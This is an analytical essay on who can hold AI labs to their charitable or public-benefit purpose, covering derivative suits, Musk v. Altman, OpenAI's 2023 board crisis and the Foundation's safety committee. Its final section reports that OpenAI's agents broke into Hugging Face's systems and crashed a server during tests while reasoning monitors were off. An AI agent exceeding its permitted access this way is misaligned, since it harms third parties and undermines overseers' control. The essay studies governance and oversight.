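For a company worth $965 billion, listing on a stock exchange lowers the value of the shares a stockholder must hold to sue from $19.3 billion (2% of the company) to $2 million, a factor of 9,650. Listing makes no difference for a company worth $100 million or less, because 2% of its shares are then worth no more than $2 million.

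Before a company this large goes public, the shareholders who could sue are mostly its founders and largest investors. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the nonprofit owns about 26% of OpenAI's PBC and Microsoft about 27%, so either could easily meet the ownership threshold for suing. Both have good commercial reasons to keep a dispute out of court. After a listing, a pension fund, a wealthy critic or a group of smaller investors could qualify. Anthropic filed to go public in the autumn of 2026, and its founders' special voting shares would not prevent an investor with $2 million of stock from qualifying to sue.

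A stockholder who brings a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, must generally have owned shares when the company made the disputed decision. Someone who bought $2 million of stock in January could not normally bring such a suit over a model that the company released the previous March.

An ordinary Delaware company has no minimum holding for derivative suits, so the owner of one share can bring one, as Open Casebook notes. A company that adopts a public benefit therefore gives its directors an additional duty that fewer people can sue to enforce. In Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the threshold applied only to derivative suits, but the current version covers any action to enforce the balancing duty. Stockholders with smaller stakes can still sue a PBC's directors over other wrongs, such as taking company money for themselves.

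A stockholder who wins is unlikely to recover much money. If the directors had no conflict of interest, their failure to balance competing interests does not normally count as disloyalty or bad faith, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for lesser failures. A more realistic outcome is a court order that requires the board to reconsider or stops a particular transaction.

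Stockholders can also remove the duty. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote to give up PBC status, but a majority of the voting stock is now usually enough. Founders who want the purpose to outlast them have to write a higher voting threshold into the certificate. A charity's directors, by contrast, cannot simply vote to hand its assets to private owners.

### Musk v. Altman

The most prominent attempt to enforce an AI lab's charitable purpose came from a donor, Elon Musk. He, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Under its founding documents, OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to make its technology open source. Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. The earliest gifts went through a fiscal sponsor, YC.org, because OpenAI did not yet have charitable status. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds,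 which are accounts at a charity where the donor recommends grants but no longer owns the money.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances, but he wrote in his private notes that November: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and it later moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property there.

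Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial in April 2026. That left claims against OpenAI and its leaders for breach of charitable trust (accepting money for a particular charitable purpose and using it for something else) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at his expense). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

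#### Whether a donor could sue

Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes course. OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject the trust claim on that ground, and argued that no charitable trust existed.

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for the OpenAI defendants without a trial. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* contains her reasoning. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest", such as a charity's trustees, to sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue the foundation that raises money for the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had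 paid for a chair in heart and chest surgery and complained that the university had not hired a qualified person to fill it.

Gonzalez Rogers placed Musk in the same position as that donor because he had funded the alleged trust and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to his gifts. OpenAI replied that he had given up any legal interest by giving his money to the sponsor and the funds. She disagreed, because he had advised them to give the money to OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's interest, a great many charitable gifts would become harder to enforce. This matters to small labs, whose early donations often pass through a fiscal sponsor.

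Musk had standing, but he still had to show that his gifts had created a trust. Under the principles the judge applied, a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had given only to support its general work. The judge left that dispute for the trial.

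#### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026, after hearing three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to accept its answer, but she agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Musk sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew enough to sue, or should have known, before August 2021. For the unjust enrichment claim, the cutoff was August 2022. Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".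 He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the true extent of the change only in 2023.

The jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI stopped at the first question on their form and never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, worth about $200 billion. The museum comparison leaves out how much the nonprofit gained, but a charity can be rich and still have abandoned its purpose.

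Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the trial judge suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, such as when somebody knew enough to sue.

Musk won on donors' standing before the trial, and other donors in California can now use his lawyers' argument. But one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so donors' standing is still an open question as a matter of precedent, as several accounts of the verdict say. Other states may follow the older rule.

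#### The trouble with leaving it to donors

The time limit makes it hard to police a lab that changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of commercial ambition may have little evidence and no obvious loss. If she waits until the change is unmistakable, the time limit may have been running for years. In California, the attorney general has ten years to bring a comparable claim, longer than anyone else, but is the least likely to sue.

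Donors may have mixed motives too. Musk negotiated for control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and by the time of the trial he controlled a competitor, xAI. California's courts have worried since 1964 about people harassing charities with lawsuits. But a self-interested plaintiff can have a good case, and the judge allowed Musk's to reach trial. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows the difficulty of relying on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

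The court acted only partly as a forum in Bovens's sense. It made OpenAI's leaders produce private notes and answer questions under oath, which no annual filing had required, but it never passed judgement on their conduct.

Donors can improve their position before they give. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that disputes over a donor's wishes usually involve a written gift agreement, which can still be hard to enforce. The Roundtable, which campaigns for donors, has promoted a model law in several states that would give donors a way to take these disputes to court. Even without such a law, a foundation making a grant to a new lab can pay in yearly instalments, define in writing what would count as abandoning the purpose, and require notice before the lab transfers research or staff to a company. If the lab then goes ahead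 with a transfer, the foundation can stop paying while it works out whether it has standing to sue.

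## Who can overrule or dismiss the people who run a lab?

A foundation can stop paying a lab that has abandoned its purpose, but it can't replace the person in charge. That power normally belongs to the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify against OpenAI, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within a week he had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

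### What a board needs

To overrule or dismiss a lab's leader, a board needs enough votes to pass a motion, and the directors who cast them have to be independent of that leader. A director whose salary or next grant depends on the chief executive may not feel free to vote against them.

The board also needs information that doesn't come through the chief executive. The Max Planck Society, which runs a large network of German research institutes, gives this job to an audit committee. Under the society's statutes, the *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), the committee receives the external auditors' reports and can order further audits, and no employee of the society may sit on it. In a small lab, directors could learn a good deal just by talking to staff once a year without the chief executive in the room.

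A board needs time and help to dismiss a chief executive, and both are easy to overlook. Directors of small labs often have other jobs, and a proper dismissal requires them to check the allegations, hear the chief executive's response and take advice from a lawyer who doesn't also work for the chief executive. The board also needs a replacement whom staff and funders will accept, preferably someone who has already agreed to take the job. Otherwise the chief executive can point out that nobody else is able to run the lab.

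An advisory board can recommend a dismissal but cannot carry one out. Some advisory bodies can also block one. The Max Planck Society's scientists belong to Sections, grouped by field, which advise its governing Senate on appointing and removing the heads of institutes. Under the statutes, the Senate shall not do either over a Section's objection. A lab that wants its advisers to have some real power could copy that clause.

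### Four ways to fill a board

| Who fills the seats | Example | Who can remove a failing board | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing directors | OpenAI's nonprofit | The directors themselves, or a court at the attorney general's request | Friends may choose friends |
| A membership | Max Planck Society | The members, by a two-thirds vote | Members may be too scattered to act |
| Outside bodies | Francis Crick Institute | Usually each body can replace its own appointees; the Charity Commission can step in if there is serious wrongdoing | Appointees may favour whoever sent them |
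| Founders | Anthropic, for three of its seven seats | The founders, or a court in extreme cases | Founders rarely vote themselves out |

A board that picks its own successors can protect an organization's purpose for decades, because nobody can buy control of the board or vote it out. It can also fill up with the chief executive's allies. OpenAI's nonprofit board picks its own members, and OpenAI announced the election of three new directors in March 2024.

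Members may be a weak check on a lab's trustees if the trustees choose them. English company law generally lets a company's members remove its directors by a simple majority. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a charity that keeps a database of crystal structures, has members, but under its *Articles of Association* the trustees, who are its directors, admit every member except the founding subscribers.

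The Max Planck Society has a broader electorate. Its members elect senators by secret ballot for six-year terms, and the Senate elects the president by a two-thirds majority. The body that elected someone can remove them with two-thirds of its votes. That person gets a hearing but cannot vote. If the Senate is failing, a quarter of the members can demand an extraordinary meeting.

The Senate has some influence over who elects it, since it admits the supporting members and appoints the scientific ones. But many senators have careers well outside the society. The Max Planck Society's *Übersicht über die Zusammensetzung des Senats der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2025) lists the federal research minister, the heads of the supervisory boards of Deutsche Telekom and Henkel, and the chair of the World Council of Churches. Such senators have little to fear from the society's president, although they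 are probably too busy to watch any one institute closely.

The Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research charity in London, gives representatives of its founding organisations seats on its board alongside independent trustees. Its *About us* page names six founding partners: the Medical Research Council, Cancer Research UK, Wellcome and three London universities. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records that two "Founder Directors" changed that year, and that Cancer Research UK's chief executive took one of the seats. Large organisations have the staff to look into a problem. But their representatives are trustees of the Crick, and English law requires them to act in its interests rather than their employers', which can be awkward when the employer is also a funder.

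Founders can keep control by holding most of the votes. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. This lets them choose three of the seven directors, while a separate trust appoints the other four (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The other shareholders could not block the founders' three candidates even if they all voted together.

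### When conflicted members abstain

A hypothetical research institute has five board seats. Its founders hold two, its main funder holds one and independent directors hold two. One of the founders is also chief executive. A motion passes only if more directors vote for it than against it.

| Motion | Everyone votes | Only the person directly concerned abstains | Anyone with a personal stake abstains |
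|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive, whom the other founder supports | Needs the funder and both independents, 3–2 | Still needs all three, 3–1 | If the other founder has a stake too, any two of the three are enough, 2–1 |
| License software to the funder's company, which the founders want and the independents oppose | Passes, 3–2 | Fails, 2–2 | If the founders own shares in that company, fails, 0–2 |

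A narrow rule, which bars only the party concerned from voting, stops the funder from voting through its own deal, but it does not affect the chief executive's position as long as her co-founder is loyal. The rule affects her position only if it also bars him, for instance because the two of them own another business together. The Max Planck Society uses a narrow rule for removals from office. It uses a wider one in its Sections, whose scientists cannot vote on whether to recommend removing the head of their own institute.

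Voting and quorum requirements can undermine a rule like this. If the bylaws require a majority of all five seats, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so two votes out of three are no longer enough to dismiss the chief executive. If a meeting needs three directors without a conflict of interest, one absence can prevent the meeting. If the chair has a casting vote, a founder who chairs the board could use it to break the 2–2 tie over the software licence in their own favour.

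### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. If Altman and Brockman both voted against a dismissal, the three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said this had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

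The outside directors had reasons to distrust what Altman told them. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to discover that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. Altman has denied trying to deceive them.

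At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved and later said it hadn't occurred to him.

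On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They also removed Brockman from the board. In a public statement the next day, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

The board's plan for replacing Altman failed almost at once. Murati did not tell her staff that her own complaints had contributed to his dismissal, and she was soon working to bring him back. Toner said of her that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Sutskever recalled that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly.

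Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly attacked the directors for risking the benefits of AI.

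Executives warned the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a legal point, because a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, which may not require the nonprofit to survive. But her reply was a poor way to win over people whose jobs were at stake.

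The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other three directors who had dismissed Altman gave up theirs, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of the new one. A chief executive who can set such conditions has a say in who supervises him.

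### The outside review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on the board.

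OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed the evidence about Altman's honesty. The lawyers were also working for a board that existed because he had returned. Still, the summary partly supports the old board, since it says that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. Toner and McCauley were not satisfied, and in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

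The review led the board to adopt a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could give future directors a source of information that Altman doesn't control.

### Too little power, or power badly used?

One explanation for the reversal is that the board never had much practical power. It could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't stop his staff from following him to a company with the money and computers to employ them. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. She helped to bring him back, so she has an interest in saying this, but the staff's letter suggests that the danger was real.

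Another explanation is that the board used its power badly. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also conceded that he had relied on secondhand knowledge for one matter in his memo, whether Altman had supported a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo.

Under the Max Planck Society's rule for removals, which requires a two-thirds majority, OpenAI's directors could still have removed Altman by 4–1, with Altman unable to vote and Brockman opposed. But they would have had to hear Altman first, which would have given them time to check Murati's accounts and find out whether she would defend the decision in front of her staff.

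A hearing would also have given Altman time to organise. Sutskever worried about this, reasonably given how quickly Altman won over the company after his dismissal. The directors could have reduced the risk by hiring their own lawyer and interviewing the main witnesses in confidence before confronting him.

The evidence that the board acted badly is strong because it comes from one of the directors as well as from the review. But a more careful board might still have lost, since Microsoft could have made the same offer after a fair hearing and employees would have been just as free to accept it. Before signing the letter, though, they would have had a fuller explanation to consider, and perhaps an interim chief executive willing to defend it.

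## Does a nonprofit parent keep OpenAI to its mission?

The nonprofit whose board dismissed Altman in 2023 still controls OpenAI, although the company proposed ending that control in December 2024. Under the proposal, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review, and her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to help with it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted it to. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025.

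### Control without a majority of the shares

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. At the restructuring, the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares that would be.

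The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock, which let the Foundation's board appoint every PBC director and remove any of them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or give other shares a vote in electing directors.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a PBC director, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Suppose every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal:

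- the other shareholders hold 100% − 26% = 74% of the votes;
- they need 66.7%, which is 66.7 ÷ 74, or about 90%, of the shares they hold;
- if Microsoft keeps its 27% out of the vote, they have only 47% and must fail.

Investors would therefore struggle to remove a director whom the Foundation supported, and even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The Foundation's position would weaken if the PBC issued many new shares. With a 10% stake, for example, it would lose the vote if holders of about 74% of the other shares voted against it. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers would survive the listing.

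The Foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Its powers last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to keep those shares.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitments to California, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains a very similar list. The most important commitment is that the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

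In the earlier example, a safety team wants two more months to test a model, at a cost of a billion dollars in sales. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the money. They could still release the model immediately if they honestly believed that humanity would be better off, perhaps because doctors would get a useful tool sooner. A court would have difficulty telling that belief from a commercial motive unless the directors had left a record of their reasons.

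The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can overrule the PBC. The memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits.

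The table lists the main commitments and what each leaves open.

| Commitment | What OpenAI must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only decisions | PBC directors ignore stockholders' interests on safety and security | Whether this covers decisions such as military contracts; it does not explicitly cover lobbying |
| Safety committee | Let the committee require safeguards and halt releases | OpenAI has not published the contract, or the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers |
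| Separate directors | Keep the committee's chair and, within a year, one more Foundation director off the PBC's board | All the other directors may sit on both boards |
| Independent majority | Give most PBC seats to people who aren't employees and have no compromising interests | The PBC's board decides who qualifies |
| Annual report | Publish the PBC's progress towards the mission at least once a year | The memorandum sets no date for the first report and no list of contents |
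| Notice | Warn California 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new PBC mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general can object but has no veto |
| Meetings | Make Foundation directors available to California's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter | The public does not learn what they discuss |

### What the attorneys general can do after a breach

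Neither attorney general can personally halt a model or dismiss a director. Each would have to persuade a judge.

California can sue over a breach of the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. The memorandum sets no fines, so the judge would have to choose a remedy, such as an order to publish an overdue report. The formal parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so California would probably act against the Foundation even if the PBC had caused the breach. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without California's consent.

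Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate information and left out nothing important. If OpenAI turned out to have misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer held. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had staked billions on it.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings can therefore go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, even if they have broken none of the listed commitments. Not For Private Gain argues that both attorneys general could intervene if the directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. This power is broader than the power to sue over a missing report, but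 harder to use, because the attorney general would have to prove why the directors acted as they did.

The 21-day notice is useful mainly because it gives California time to go to court before a deal closes. During those three weeks, Bonta can hire experts to examine the deal at the Foundation's expense.

### Two requests to delay a model

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The best evidence in its favour came out seven months later in *Musk v. Altman*, when the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more data before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

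Kolter's testimony mostly meets the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed. It names a person, gives a number and describes a stop that somebody has used. But the public does not know when the committee asked for the two delays, which models it held up or what worried it. The committee predates the restructuring, so one or both requests may have come before October 2025. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may never have asked them to give up much.

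Outsiders know little about whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments, and would know even less if Musk hadn't sued. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, largely because nothing public suggested a breach. It listed three as potentially breached, one as partly met and three as uncertain or not yet due. The attorneys general may know much more from their private meetings, but they haven't published their own assessment.

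The first annual report was supposed to fill some of these gaps. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026 and does not appear to have done so by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The anniversary was the natural deadline, and a company that wanted credit for its governance had good reason to meet it. OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late, because the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without specifying when the first year ends.

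### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI met another deadline seven weeks early when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he counts as the second director who serves only the nonprofit. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

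The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but suggests it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. Even if that was the motive, the committee gained a member who can question OpenAI's researchers about technical details and who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

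Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. As Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the mission, but as PBC directors they also have to consider investors on anything except safety and security. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss PBC directors, so its board would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss its own members.

Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that if most of these directors were loyal primarily to the PBC, the power to dismiss would be "effectively meaningless". It added that the Class N shares would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. To address divided loyalties, the memorandum provides for annual training on the duties that directors owe to each board. Training may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but it does not add directors who could outvote her current colleagues.

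The same problem may affect the safety committee. According to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, OpenAI had named four members before the restructuring. If the three besides Kolter stayed on when Christiano arrived, three of the committee's five members would sit on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told the article's reporters that the committee needed more independence to work well.

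Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties don't show that anyone voted improperly. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most of the board is independent under a narrow definition. But the PBC's board chooses the definition, and the mission-only rule would not normally apply to a commercial contract.

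Even a director with no outside interests has a financial reason to favour growth. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the PBC's shares become ten times as valuable. If 26% of the PBC was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth $500 billion, so it would have to be worth $5 trillion by 2040, ignoring any new shares. A bigger endowment could pay for a great deal of medical research, so a director could favour speed in good faith. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive may bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

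Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The transfer would have eliminated the overlapping boards. But an independent foundation with a large amount of stock would have had no say over which models OpenAI released, unless the attorneys general had also given it the committee's powers.

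### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. The PBC's directors were supposed to consider only the mission when deciding how to test and supervise such agents, because that is a question of safety and security.

OpenAI may have put a release schedule ahead of a safety concern. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Even if the report is right, it would not by itself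 prove a breach of the agreement. The mission-only rule binds the PBC's directors, so a breach would depend on what they knew and decided.

OpenAI had later opportunities to involve the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's responders on 27 June linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these problems, or about earlier failures to contain models, before the attack became public.

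If nobody did, the way the committee gets its information may be part of the reason. Kolter is entitled to see whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive, so he won't automatically hear of a problem that executives don't report to them. The committee can ask for more, as it has done before releases, but these tests took place inside the company, without a release to give it an obvious occasion to ask.

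The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because it doesn't stop a model from causing damage during a test. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have required OpenAI to monitor the tests more closely. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on the tests. But part-time directors would have needed someone to tell them about that gap, or enough help to find it themselves.

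They seem to have had little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the PBC, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive. When lawyers asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It's reasonable for the company to employ the researchers, but a committee that relies entirely on them will find it hard to tell when they have missed something.

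The Foundation has the power to fix this. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could request five full-time investigators, for example, but nine of its eleven members are also directors of the PBC, which would have to pay for them.

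After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain credits the company with the pause, without mentioning the committee, and points out that the framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In November OpenAI brought in outside assessors to work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

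The investigation soon led to a dispute among the company's staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had fired safety employees who were involved in it. Three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. A committee with its own investigators could have checked both accounts against evidence it had gathered.

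### How far the critics are right

Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. The *OpenAI Report Card* charges that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and then dismantled its safety teams. The first charge is based on the reworded mission statement in the nonprofit's tax form for 2024. But the attorneys general held OpenAI to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which includes the safe development of the technology, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

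OpenAI disputes part of the charge about its safety teams. According to the Report Card, OpenAI dissolved four of them over about two years, the last being the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's end in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

Not For Private Gain credits the committee with the two delays and asks for evidence of everything else, which makes its complaint harder to answer. The committee probably does restrain OpenAI over model releases, but nothing public suggests that it restrained the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing when the committee first heard about the agents' behaviour and what it did next.

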